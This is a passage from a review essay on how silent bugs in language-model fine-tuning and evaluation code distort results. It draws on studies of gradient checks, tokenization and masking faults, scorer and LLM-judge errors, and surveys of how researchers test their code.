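where g is the framework's gradient, g_ref is the reference gradient and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The group fails if

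s > 4 · max(F₁, F₂)

F₁ is the difference between two identical runs of the framework, measured in the same way. F₂ is the difference between the reference in 16-bit and in 32-bit precision. If F₁ is 0.002 and F₂ is 0.01, the limit is 0.04.

A fault in DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows why the check tests each group of weights separately. With the model split across eight GPUs, one set of normalization weights received eight times its correct gradient. For those weights alone, g = 8g_ref and s = 7. But if the norm of their correct gradient is 0.5% of the whole model's, s for the whole model is 7 × 0.005 = 0.035, which is under the limit in the example.

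The threshold of four times the noise leaves little margin for error. In tests on three models, runs without a known defect reached 3.44 times the noise, and the mildest known defect that failed the check reached 4.35 times, so a slightly milder defect could pass.

Most people who fine-tune a model alone could not use this check as it stands, because they usually train with Hugging Face's version of the model. Wen and colleagues use that version as their reference, so the check would compare the code with itself. It would still be useful for testing a changed setting, such as lower precision or packing several conversations into one sequence.

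### Which checks found the problems first

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied Plumbline to 13 combinations of five open models and three training frameworks. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. A coding agent ran the checks and traced the causes, and a person confirmed each problem.

| What found the problem first | All problems | Silent problems |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of data, loading, saving, export and optimizer | 26 | 23 |
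| Comparison of one step's gradients | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code | 4 | 2 |
| Whole runs | 21 | 1 |

Of the 32 silent problems, 29 were first found by comparing a single part with a reference. Under Teschner's template, most of these comparisons count as integration tests, because they combine real components, such as a tokenizer and a chat template, or a checkpoint and the code that loads it. The whole runs mainly revealed problems that stopped or destabilized training, such as running out of memory on long conversations.

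The order of discovery slightly understates how well whole runs detect problems, because some of the quicker checks ran before them. A better measure is the number of silent problems present in runs that passed, which was at least 16. But a run only had to follow its recipe and train stably to pass. Wen and colleagues recorded how each run compared with an earlier accepted one, without yet judging the result. Their figures are therefore strong evidence against relying on a smoothly falling loss, but weaker evidence against a system test with a known answer, like the one with the Y and N tokens.

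The mask for GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply, so training did not teach the model to stop. The label test in the fine-tuning project catches this fault, which barely changes the loss curve. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.00, followed by an end token with a loss of 3.00. The correct average is 203/201, or about 1.01, but the faulty program reports 1.00, which looks slightly better.

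Each layer of gpt-oss-20b contains 32 alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a fault in the loading code transposed one weight matrix in every expert. The matrices were square, so their shapes were still correct. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed its convergence checks. The agent found the fault by reading the code, and the gradient check confirmed it.

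Checking the starting loss could have exposed the fault. Uniform guessing over V tokens gives a loss of ln V, so a loss of 17.08 would require a vocabulary of about 26 million tokens, far more than any language model has. A pretrained model isn't expected to have a loss of ln V, but ln V is still a useful upper limit, because a released model that does worse than uniform guessing on ordinary text is almost certainly broken.

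Other faults left both the starting loss and the curve looking normal. In one run, the optimizer updated weights stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, at a learning rate of 0.000005, and 92% of the sampled weights that the update should have changed kept their old values. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so the result of adding 0.000005 rounds back to the original number. A lone researcher could easily cause this fault by storing weights in 16 bits to fit a model on one GPU. Some weights in each layer still change, so a check that every layer changes would probably pass. Detecting the fault requires counting how many individual weights change.

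When training of GLM-5.3-Flash resumed, the optimizer had lost its step count. The resumed run's loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. Adam uses the step count to correct its running averages early in training. With its usual settings, restarting the count late in a run would make each update less than a third of its correct size for the next hundred steps. The save-and-resume test in the fine-tuning project would not detect this, because it uses gradient descent with momentum, which needs no step count. The researcher should repeat that test with the real optimizer and compare the result with an uninterrupted run.

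### One fine-tuning project in two frameworks

Tran and Dang worked on a scale much closer to one researcher's. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 168,574 medical questions with written explanations. Their Windows workstation had two GPUs, with 8 and 12 GB of memory. They trained the model once with PyTorch and once with numbat, a framework they had written in Zig, using the same written specification for both.

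They compared the two at four levels, ordered so that a failure at one level can explain failures at later ones:

1. **Arithmetic.** Individual operations should agree, and so should the loss on held-out text before training. Both programs gave 3.672389.
2. **Loading.** Every parameter should match after each program has loaded the released model.
3. **Rendering.** The same conversation should produce exactly the same tokens.
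4. **Trajectory.** The held-out loss should agree throughout training. Tran and Dang compared it at 42 points and also compared the sizes of the gradients.

The two programs' held-out losses differed by 0.134% on average and by 0.316% at most. Neither program's loss was consistently higher, as the sign of the difference changed 12 times. Tran and Dang used only one random seed, so we don't know how much two runs of the same program would differ. They also note that two different models can have the same average loss.

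Before reaching this agreement, they found 17 faults, five of which caused visible failures. The most damaging was a rendering fault that put the conversations into a generic chat layout instead of the one Qwen3 was trained on. It raised the held-out loss by 0.15 (5.8%) while the training measurements looked normal. Correcting two arithmetic faults changed the loss by only 0.0003. This is a single comparison in one project, but it agrees with Plumbline's results, where wrong tokens or masks were the largest group of silent problems (11 of 32).

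Qwen's format is easy to get wrong in other ways. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that Qwen's templates add a reasoning block only to the last reply in a conversation. When all the replies are trained on at once, the earlier ones lack this block, unlike the replies the model generates in use. The researchers therefore split each conversation into several training examples, each ending with the reply to be learned.

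Tran and Dang also recorded which kinds of observation exposed each fault. Unit tests exposed two, the initial loss two, the rendering comparison two and the training trajectory four, with some overlap. Calling numbat from other programming languages exposed four. They did not attribute seven faults to any of these observations. Tran and Dang reconstructed the record from their development notes and did not reintroduce each fault to see which methods would catch it, so the counts are not a reliable way to rank the methods.

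A PyTorch user would also gain less from a second framework than the number 17 suggests. Many of the faults were in numbat or in the programs that called it, so someone who had never written numbat would not have had them. Tran and Dang conclude that the method is practical because running the second version takes about as many resources as running the first, but they leave out the work of writing it. The rendering comparison, by contrast, needs only a handful of conversations and no second training run.

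In one smaller incident from the project, the evaluation code left out the LoRA adapter, so the held-out loss stayed at its starting value and training seemed to have failed. Later, an automatic rule reacted to one noisy batch and stopped a run at update 8,912 of 10,536. The checkpoint did not contain the optimizer's running averages, so the loss curve has a break where the run resumed. The save-and-resume test in the fine-tuning project catches this omission.

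### Rules from programs that work

A researcher without a second implementation can still compare a program's behaviour with that of good programs written for other tasks. Jiang and colleagues' tool, TrainCheck, automates this. It records the library calls and the changes to the model and optimizer while a well-made example program runs, then uses the record to generate candidate rules of five general kinds. For example, a rule may require that one call come before another, that a call cause a certain change, or that two values stay equal.

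For each candidate rule, TrainCheck then collects the cases in which the rule held and those in which it failed, and searches for a condition that separates them. If it finds one, it keeps the rule with that condition; otherwise it discards the rule. It can therefore keep rules that apply only in special circumstances, which it would reject if it simply counted how often each rule held.

During the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, some layers had copies on several GPUs that should have stayed identical. A bug limited the size of the gradients on only one GPU, so the copies drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and nobody noticed for ten days. TrainCheck exposed the bug one step after it took effect, using the rule that a parameter should be equal on all GPUs unless it is split between them. The rule needed this exception because most parameters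 in the example program were deliberately split, and without it the rule failed 38 times for every time it held.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors to test TrainCheck, which detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Monitors of the loss, accuracy and gradient size detected only two, and in both cases the model had stopped learning entirely. An alarm did not count if the corrected program also raised it. These errors extend well beyond the model itself, and torchtest2 could reach only three of the 18 errors in the public collection.

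The result depends on having suitable examples. For the 18 detectable errors, rules from two similar programs had an average detection rate of 82%, compared with 76% for rules from five randomly chosen tutorials. False alarms also take time to sort out. In one investigation, 52 of 100 reported violations pointed to the fault. Some of the others came from rules that made sense only for the example program, such as requiring dropout to be exactly 0.5.

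Small tests with known answers could catch the two errors that TrainCheck missed. In one, the trainer miscalculated the number of steps when it combined several micro-batches, and stopped too early. With 100 examples, micro-batches of five and four micro-batches per update, a test should check that the trainer makes exactly five updates. In the other, the checkpoint left out some of the model's weights. A test can detect this by saving the model, loading it and comparing every parameter.

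Jiang and colleagues' tool TTrace (later renamed nnTrace) compares a multi-GPU program with a single-GPU reference. It detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework. TTrace took 54 seconds to detect the bug that took 6 hours and 40 minutes to show up in the loss curve. It can also locate a fault by giving each part of both programs the same input, so that an error in one part doesn't affect the results of the next. Someone with one GPU doesn't need the tool, but can use the same technique to find which stage of a pipeline is wrong.

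### An adapter that missed most of its layers

Torrielli and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.6-27B on a single GPU, using code written for older models. The code selected layers for the adapter by name. Only a quarter of Qwen3.6-27B's token-mixing layers, which let each token draw on the others, use standard attention and have the names the code searched for. The rest use a newer design, Gated DeltaNet, and have different names, so the adapter would have missed them.

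Torrielli and colleagues report that with the original name pattern, the training loss does not fall as far as a standard model's. Because the loss still falls, a researcher could notice this only by knowing what level to expect. Someone without a comparable earlier run might blame the data or the learning rate.

Several of the checks described so far would miss this fault because they only examine adapter matrices that exist. Those matrices can all receive gradients and be in the optimizer even though the program never created the others. The test needs an expected count from another source, such as the model's published configuration. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, so a test that counts the token-mixing layers with an adapter should find 64. With the old pattern, it would find 16.

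Matching every linear layer is unsafe. In Qwen3.6-27B, it would include the vision encoder, which gets no gradient when the training data contain only text. Torrielli and colleagues wrote a new pattern that covers both kinds of token-mixing layer. They also fixed a data-selection window that was off by one position, a mistake that a unit test with five numbered items would expose.

### Checks that one person can afford

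These studies count only the faults that somebody found, so the number remaining is unknown. Plumbline, for example, does not establish whether the gradients of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are correct, because the model had no suitable reference implementation. Tran and Dang's two programs followed the same specification, so a mistake in it would have affected both.

The Plumbline figures also come from large models, which ran on 8 to 128 GPUs. Problems with hanging clusters or layers split across GPUs may never affect a lone researcher. But four of Plumbline's seven groups of problems concern tokens and masks, optimizer updates, resumed runs and converted checkpoints, all of which can also occur on one machine. These groups contain 34 of the 61 problems and 25 of the 32 silent ones. Some of those 25 depended on large-scale features, such as a table of parameters split across GPUs, so the share that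 could affect one person is somewhat lower.

The faults that remain relevant mostly occur where one component passes something to another. Few of the checks for them need more than one GPU. The times in the table are rough estimates for a small model and exclude the time to write each check.

| Check | Time | Real fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tokens and labels with the official template | Seconds | Missing end token, generic chat layout |
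| Compare the released model's starting loss with ln V | A minute | Transposed expert weights |
| Count the layers that have an adapter | Seconds | Adapter missing from most token-mixing layers |
| Count the individual weights that one step changes | A minute | Updates lost to rounding |
| Compare a resumed run with an uninterrupted one | Minutes | Lost step count |
| Export the model after a step at learning rate zero | Minutes | Faulty checkpoint conversion |
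| Run one batch with and without the compiler | Minutes | Wrong output from compiled code |

A researcher with time for only one of these checks should probably choose the comparison of tokens and labels. Wrong tokens and masks were the most common silent problem in the Plumbline results and the most damaging one in Tran and Dang's, and the check doesn't need a GPU.

If the pipeline already uses the official template, comparing its output with that template proves nothing. The researcher can instead build the prompt the model would receive in use, up to the start of its reply, and check that the training example begins with exactly the same tokens. The labels should then cover everything after that point, including the end token. Plumbline checks every conversation in the training data, not just a sample, and a lone researcher can do the same. This matters because the program may format only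 a rare kind of conversation wrongly, such as one with a tool call.

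## Case reports: evaluation code that produced wrong scores

Faults in evaluation code directly change published scores, and researchers sometimes report the ones they find in their own work. These reports show what went wrong and how someone noticed, but not how often such faults occur.

### Answers that the scorer misread

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, studied how the software wrapped around a language model affects its scores on safety benchmarks. Gringras, the sole author, built the pipeline with substantial help from language models. In a side comparison of agent frameworks, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK seemed to differ by 48 points on simple factual questions. The scorer had a fallback pattern that accepted any capital letter standing alone, so in a reply beginning "I can determine that" it took "I" as the answer. Replies averaged one character in CrewAI and 765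 in the SDK, so the fault mostly affected the SDK. It caused errors of 32 to 41 points.

Gringras restricted the pattern to the letters A to E, and the gap fell to 15 points. Even the corrected pattern would match the first word of "A transformer uses attention" as option A. The study's main scorer already rejected letters that were not among a question's options, but Gringras wrote the second scorer later, under more time pressure, and left that check out. Reusing the main scorer or writing a unit test with one long reply would have avoided the fault.

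Gringras found the fault by reading raw replies beside their scores. A specification curve, which repeats a statistical analysis under many defensible choices, had not revealed it, because every version of the analysis started from the same misread letters.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and compared them with the originals. They prompted the models to state the answer on a final line, but their scorer searched the whole reply and recorded the last option mentioned. If a model answered B and then explained why C was wrong, the scorer recorded C. This penalised models that wrote long explanations, and on one set of questions it favoured the fine-tuned model by 29.8 points. The extractor test in the fine-tuning project uses a reply of this kind.

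That project's corrected extractor takes the last stated answer, which can change scores a lot. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before answering, and Gringras raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 76.7% to 93.0% by using the last answer marker, such as "Answer: (A)", instead of the first.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos's scorer also misread numbers. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so 114.200 is a six-digit number and 3,5 is three and a half. The scorer deleted commas and read the result as an English number, which gave 114.2 and 35. It marked only five correct answers out of 1,100 as wrong. But deleting commas is also the obvious fix for the comma fault in the arithmetic example, so a researcher could easily introduce this fault while fixing that one. Two unit tests with Greek numbers would have caught the fault, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos noticed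 only when they reread the scorer to reuse it as a training reward.

A scorer written by someone else can also produce wrong scores. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals. Singh worked alone and wrote the analysis code, but took the scorer from LM Eval, a widely used evaluation harness. LM Eval has two ways of extracting answers for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The strict one expects a number after four hash signs, so it rejected "#### $18" because of the dollar sign. It discarded 617 of 1,000 replies from a small Qwen model, and another extractor marked 336 of those correct. Accuracy on the same replies was 23.2% with strict extraction and 56.6% without it.

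Singh then compared the two extractors on 200 problems. The strict one changed 91 marks (45.5%), all from right to wrong. Compressing the model changed 28.7% of the marks on average, so the choice of extractor affected the marks more than the compression under study did.

The easiest safeguard is to print how many replies the scorer could not parse, since 617 out of 1,000 is hard to overlook. Comparing this number before and after fine-tuning also helps. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Qwen model, the share of mathematics replies without the requested final line rose from 3.3% to 18.2% after fine-tuning, and accuracy fell from 92.9% to 83.3%. Among replies that did have the line, accuracy was 96.0% before and 95.8% after. Most of the apparent loss in mathematics was therefore probably due to formatting, although the replies with the line may have been answers to easier questions.

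### Questions and settings that were not as intended

Gringras's framework comparison had a second fault. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes questions that the accompanying text does not answer, and one of the options for these is "unknown". The data file stores the options separately from the question, and the code for the agent frameworks never added them to the prompt. Four models in three frameworks never chose "unknown" because they weren't shown it. This looked like evidence that agent frameworks make models much more biased. Gringras thinks the results of both faults would have convinced anyone who didn't read the prompts and replies. A test could check that the prompt contains the text of every option.

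The main study also discarded 2,000 replies that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, and 66 whose stored prompt belonged to another question. If a provider returns the model's name with each reply, the program can check that it matches the name requested.

Default settings cause similar trouble. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos re-evaluated a model without setting an explicit flag, the software formatted the prompts with reasoning switched off, and four GPUs ran for four hours generating the wrong kind of reply. Only 1.1% of the replies lacked the final answer line, compared with 24% in an earlier evaluation. They ran the current scorer on the saved replies from that evaluation and got 24.1%, so the difference had to be in the new replies. Checking ten trial replies for any reasoning would have taken a few minutes at most.

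In LM Eval, turning on the chat template also moves the worked examples from the user's message into separate turns. Singh found that this lowered accuracy on 200 problems from 57.5% to 51.5%. The net drop of six points understates the effect, because 30 answers became wrong and 18 became right.

One quick test, which doesn't need a model, covers the missing options and both defaults. The researcher reads one complete prompt carefully, saves it in the test file, and has the test check that the program reproduces it exactly.

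Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew two of their results because of faults in the test questions. Of 450 logic problems, 175 shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Their script had checked other sources for such overlaps but skipped the source of these problems, because they assumed that only the evaluation used it. Removing the overlapping problems changed the models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. An automatic check of every source would have caught the overlap.

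The other problem was a bias in the test data. They had translated arithmetic problems into Greek with the same commercial model that wrote many of their training examples, so the fine-tuned models had been trained on its style. The original model scored 95.6% on 250 human-translated problems but only 90.7% on the machine-translated ones, while the fine-tuned models did slightly better on the machine translations. No test of the code could have revealed this bias, and they found it only because they had kept the human translations for comparison.

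### Failures recorded as successes

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a 3,700-line harness, written partly in Python and partly in Go, for comparing AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. A default value in one language's code hid the verdict computed in the other, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Gilda and Gilda report that unit tests, integration tests and inspection of the output all missed the fault, which they found only through a forensic analysis of the database.

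This case seems to count against the template, but that depends largely on what the tests contained. Each part could pass its unit tests because the fault was in the connection between them. An integration test would also pass if every script in it succeeded, since the default verdict would then be correct. A test that runs an always-failing script through the whole harness and checks the verdict in the database should expose the fault. It serves the same purpose as the always-wrong stub model.

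The harness's output format also changed 13 times in five weeks. After changes like these, an analysis script can compare scores from incompatible versions without raising an error. If each results file includes a version number, the script can check that the versions are compatible and stop if they aren't.

### Faults in shared harnesses

Zhao and colleagues chose their 57 harnesses from a curated list of machine-learning tools and from GitHub searches with 25 phrases such as "evaluation library". Each project had at least 500 GitHub stars and some activity in the past year. They collected 19,638 issues (public reports and requests from users and developers) and kept the 16,560 that concerned running an evaluation. They classified a sample of 377 by hand and used a language model, calibrated on that sample, to classify the rest.

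They sorted the issues into ten categories by cause. The most common were missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs, outputs or the program's state (17.2%). Algorithmic errors, where the code runs but computes the wrong result, accounted for 8.3%, or about 1,370 issues. The other six causes ranged from broken external dependencies (7.6%) to mishandled memory and other resources (2.9%).

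Of the algorithmic errors, 43.3% arose where a harness scores individual answers and another 11.0% where it combines the scores, which is a good reason to concentrate tests on the scorer. We can't infer from these figures how often scores are wrong, because many issues are requests or questions, popular projects attract more reports, and people report only the faults they notice. The figures also aren't weighted by severity.

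Very small tests could have exposed several of the faults that Zhao and colleagues describe:

| Harness | Fault | Small test |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Evaluate | A score for image overlap ignored false positives | Calculate one case with a false positive by hand |
| LM Eval | Summaries got overlap scores near 1.0 on every task in a benchmark | Score an unrelated summary |
| LM Eval | Fixed list positions for "unknown" answers misclassified over 8,000 answers in a different dataset | Score a few known answers from that dataset |
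| LM Eval | Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on trivia with one inference package and 0.070 with another | Run the same ten questions through both |
| COMET | Two models ignored a setting that changes how they combine layers | Change the setting and check that the score changes |

The image score was meant to be intersection over union, which divides the number of correctly marked pixels by the number marked by the model, the answer key or both. With 80 pixels marked correctly, 40 marked wrongly and 20 missed, the score should be 80/140, or 0.57. The code left the 40 wrongly marked pixels out of the denominator and would have reported 80/100, or 0.80. A perfect answer scores 1 under both formulas, so a test using a stub model that is always right would not have revealed the error. A user found it by comparing the output with a reference implementation.

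Only 13 of the 57 harnesses (22.8%) could estimate the uncertainty of a score. With the other 44, the researcher has to calculate it separately to tell whether a small change could be due to chance. Only five harnesses could warn that a score had dropped between runs.

### When the scorer is another model

A search pattern can't grade an essay or a piece of advice, so researchers often have a second language model, called a judge, grade the replies. In the single-author paper *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) tested a judge on short model-written Python programs, which can also be checked in other ways. Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation that used 421 problems to compare three models. These were an original Qwen model and two versions of it with further training.

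In the repeat, most answers from the two trained versions were not valid Python. For the version trained with a judge's approval as its reward, the share of invalid answers rose from 0.42% to 66.90%, nearly always because of a stray or mismatched closing bracket. Fetanat could not determine the cause because records of the original model files and settings were incomplete.

The judge was a larger Qwen model that read the problem, a reference solution and the answer. It approved 60.56% of the damaged version's invalid answers and 83.35% of the valid ones. The published score hid this because it counted a problem as solved if the judge approved at least one of many attempts. With 32 attempts per problem, the score fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within 128 attempts.

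| Check | Original model | Damaged version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 97.15 | 96.44 |
| Judge and valid syntax | 97.15 | 66.51 |
| Running the tests | 44.18 | 28.27 |

If a problem counts as solved when the judge approves any attempt, wrong approvals inflate the score more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a model never answers correctly and the judge wrongly approves 5% of its answers. If the mistakes are independent, the model will seem to solve 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81% of problems with 32 attempts each and 99.9% with 128. The inflation is smaller if the mistakes cluster on certain problems, but a researcher should still report the single-attempt score.

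Fetanat recommends reporting every judge score with the share of answers that pass Python's syntax check. The check would have exposed this damage immediately, without running the code. Other tasks may have a similar minimum requirement, such as valid JSON or a reply in the right language.

The scores from running the tests were also flawed, because the prompts for MBPP, one of the two problem sets, left out the function name that the tests call. A correct program could fail by using a different name. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the original model's score on that set rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. The missing names, rather than errors by the judge, may therefore account for much of the gap between the judge's scores and the test scores. A test of the evaluation code could check that each prompt contains the function name its problem's tests call.

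### Measuring a judge's mistakes

To measure a judge's error rates, a researcher can mark a sample of replies by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model wrote each reply. Let s be the share of correct replies that the judge approves, and f the share of wrong replies that it approves. A model with true accuracy p will then on average receive a score of

q = sp + f(1 − p)

which gives p = (q − f)/(s − f). With s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a true accuracy of 50% appears as 55%, and 60% appears as 62%. A real gain of ten points therefore looks like seven.

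A false gain can appear if fine-tuning changes the judge's error rates. Suppose the fine-tuned model sounds more confident, and f rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If the model is still right half the time, it scores 60% instead of 55%, which matches the false gain in the arithmetic example. The hand-marked sample should therefore include replies from both models. With 100 wrong replies from each, the difference between 0.2 and 0.3 is 1.6 standard deviations, but with 300 from each it is about 2.8.

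Testing the judge with deliberately broken answers takes less marking. The researcher takes answers known to be right, changes a number or removes a step in each, and counts how many the judge still approves. Harmless edits can serve as the control, as in the contest-programming study.

Fetanat tried a version of this by adding a stray bracket to about 10% to 60% of the original model's answers. The judge's 32-attempt score moved by at most 0.24 points, so the score is insensitive to this damage. The score doesn't show how many broken answers the judge approved, because an undamaged answer to the same problem could still earn the approval. Counting the judge's verdicts on individual answers would show how many broken ones it approved.

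Checking one judge against another is weaker evidence, because two models can share a mistake, just as independent programmers can. Gringras had GPT-5.2 mark 200 replies again, and it agreed with the main judge on 179 of the 198 that could be compared. Simple rules are not necessarily safer than a judge. If Gringras had used keywords instead of the judge to detect refusals, then by the judge's standard four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated.

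The code that prepares replies for the judge needs tests too. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's study, a bug left a stray marker in front of correct answers from one model, so the judge marked them wrong. After the fix, the results showed an improvement in the model's Greek instead of a decline. A test comparing the text sent to the judge with the expected text for one saved reply would have caught the bug.

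### Reproducing a published score

Tests with stub models don't check how the pipeline handles real models' replies. To check this, a researcher can evaluate a released model that has a published score and see whether the pipeline reproduces it. A user found the summary-scoring fault in LM Eval by comparing its output with published results.

A mismatch between two scores is hard to interpret because the set-ups that produced them may differ. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. Each used a different prompt, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, its scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much when the implementation stayed the same.

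If a model's accuracy is 77% on 198 questions, randomness in its answers can give the score from a single run a standard deviation of up to three points. A scorer that is off by five points could therefore still appear to reproduce the published score. Averaging 16 runs on the same questions reduces the standard deviation to at most 0.75 points. Epoch AI reports that evaluators usually average between 8 and 32 runs of such benchmarks.

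Running a model through an outside service can also change its score. Epoch AI found services that cut replies short, returned empty ones or rejected requests when busy. In its experiment, a request that still failed after three retries counted as a wrong answer. For agents, the software around the model affects scores even more. On a programming benchmark, changing that software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

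Some evaluations deliberately use a different set-up from the model developers' own. *dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026) compares language models that can fill in words in any order, and runs all of them with the same decoding procedure instead of the one each developer released. This makes the comparison more even, but the scores should not be expected to match those the developers published.

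Matching total scores can also hide disagreements on individual questions. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Faults in a scorer can cancel out in the same way. Comparing results question by question would reveal them, but this requires published marks for each question. None of the 16 claims about compressed models that Singh audited came with such marks for the relevant tasks.

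Even a perfect match with a published score is evidence that the scorer works only for the model that the researcher ran. In the arithmetic example, the original model writes commas, so the faulty scorer would give it a lower score than a published evaluation that accepted them. If the original model had left out commas and fine-tuning had taught it to add them, the original's score would have matched, and the fault would have appeared as a false drop in performance after fine-tuning.

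### When the developer wants a particular result

Teschner's template merges system tests with user tests because the developer and the user are the same person. This works only if that person judges the output as critically as an outsider would. A researcher who hopes for an improvement may look for bugs only when the score is disappointing.

Honest researchers can produce this bias. Suppose fine-tuning has no effect in 100 projects, but a fault adds five points to the score in 20 of them and subtracts five in another 20. If researchers investigate only the drops, and find and fix the fault 80% of the time, 20 false gains and four false losses remain, and the average reported gain is 0.8 points. If they investigated the gains as carefully, four of each would remain and the average would be zero.

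Kirouane and Petrocheilos write that each of their false results survived review because it agreed with what they expected. An earlier draft also reported that their Qwen model had improved on commonsense questions, from 63.2% to 75.8%. But the 63.2% was a different model's score before fine-tuning. Qwen had started at 82.4%, so fine-tuning had lowered its score by 6.6 points.

They were slower to accept a disappointing result. When fine-tuning failed to raise accuracy, they blamed the training data and spent several weeks building five more datasets before measuring how much the score varied by chance. Changing only the random seed moved the score by up to 7.7 points, more than any of the differences they had been trying to explain.

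But people can also believe results they don't want. One of the withdrawn findings was a three-point loss on commonsense questions, which appeared in all 12 fine-tuned models they compared. The loss was believable because it looked like catastrophic forgetting, a well-known side effect in which a model loses earlier abilities during further training. When they asked the models for only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. An outside tester from the same field might well have accepted the same explanation, even without sharing their hopes.

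It also makes sense to have the developer judge the output, because nobody else knows as well what it should look like. Gringras found both faults in the framework comparison by reading prompts and replies. Kirouane and Petrocheilos recognised that 1.1% was far too low a share of missing answer lines for their model. Gilda and Gilda suspected a bug when scores in their harness did not rise above 90.5% of the best known result. The limit was real, because the language model kept choosing the same component for its solutions. An outsider with only a written specification might not have questioned any of these numbers.

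This knowledge helps only if the researcher checks the right records. Gilda and Gilda could not find the false successes by inspecting the output, because it already contained the wrong verdicts. Registering the analysis in advance, as Gringras did, prevents a researcher from choosing a scoring rule after seeing its effect, but the registered plan can itself be wrong. Gringras's first plan included questions meant to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, that were about facts instead.

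Automated tests have an advantage here because they pass or fail regardless of whether the final score is welcome. A researcher who writes them before the first real run has no result to protect yet. The researcher can also plan the reading in advance, for example by deciding to read 30 replies marked right and 30 marked wrong from each model, with the models' names hidden, before calculating any totals. The replies marked right are easy to neglect, but they contain the errors of a scorer that is too generous. If 10% of them are wrong, reading 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one error.

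## Surveys and repository studies: how researchers test, and what stops them

Tests that take a few minutes to write would have caught many of the faults in the case reports. Surveys of scientists and machine-learning developers give a rough idea of how many people write such tests and what stops the others, although few single out people who work alone.

### Who tests research code

O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, questioned 868 scientists who program, nearly all of them in the United States. Graduate students were the largest group. Only 21 respondents called themselves research software engineers, people whose main job is writing software for research. The survey covered version control, testing, code review and continuous integration, and 191 respondents (22%) had heard of none of them. Among those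 who knew about unit, regression or system tests, fewer than half used each kind regularly. (A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work.)

Eisty, Kanewala and Carver (2025), in *Testing Research Software*, got very different answers from 131 developers:

| Kind of test | Respondents who use it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 116 | 89% |
| Regression | 106 | 81% |
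| Integration | 86 | 66% |
| System | 72 | 55% |
| Acceptance | 48 | 37% |

Much of the difference probably comes from who answered each survey. Eisty and colleagues recruited respondents through mailing lists and chat groups about research software, and 82% considered themselves research software engineers. Someone who never tests has little reason to join such a group or fill in a questionnaire about testing. A lone AI researcher probably falls somewhere between the two samples. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, the 57 computer and information scientists reported using the four practices more than respondents in any other field, even after accounting for programming experience.

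*Requirements Engineering for Research Software* (2024) summarises a 2022 international survey of 1,324 people, whose projects typically had one to three developers. For 53% of respondents, the project had a "bus factor" of one, meaning it depended on a single person. Sixty percent ran tests on their own, and 50% used continuous integration.

In the survey by Eisty and colleagues, the closest data on solo developers come from 19 respondents whose projects had less than one full-time post. Of these, 78% placed their testing towards the unsystematic end of the scale, and only six had written down what their tests should cover. The group is an imperfect match for solo developers because two people can share half a post, and a researcher working alone full-time would belong to the next group up.

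### What stops them

Researchers commonly struggle to test their code because they don't know what the correct output should be. When Eisty and colleagues asked developers how often they had this trouble, 75 of 129 answered "often" or "frequently", and nobody answered "never". One respondent wrote that "real physics problems don't have exact solutions". The difficulty limited how many tests 56 people ran, and 13 of those 56 had tests that they never ran. Of the 126 people who answered a question about numerical error, 79 had trouble deciding how much to tolerate.

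None of the respondents mentioned metamorphic testing, which can check code without a known correct answer. The questionnaire didn't ask about it by name, so this is only weak evidence that they don't use it. But 114 of the 131 had never taken a formal course that covered testing, so many may not have come across it.

Researchers also have little incentive to learn how to test. According to *No Free Lunch* (2024), universities often don't reward work on software quality and rarely include testing in researchers' training. The paper describes a course at Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden in which students wrote tests for real research software, which also gives a small project some outside testers. Teschner cites a survey of programmers in general, who did not enjoy writing tests. Most said they tested systematically, yet they could not say what makes a good test.

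AI coding tools may further weaken the incentive to test. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, scientists who accepted more lines of generated code at a time felt more productive (a correlation of 0.31), while those who used testing, review and version control more felt less productive. The survey did not measure whether their code was correct. It dates from July and August 2025, when 64% of the scientists who used such tools relied mainly on ChatGPT, so it gives little idea of how researchers check a pipeline written entirely by a coding agent.

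### Writing the test before seeing the output

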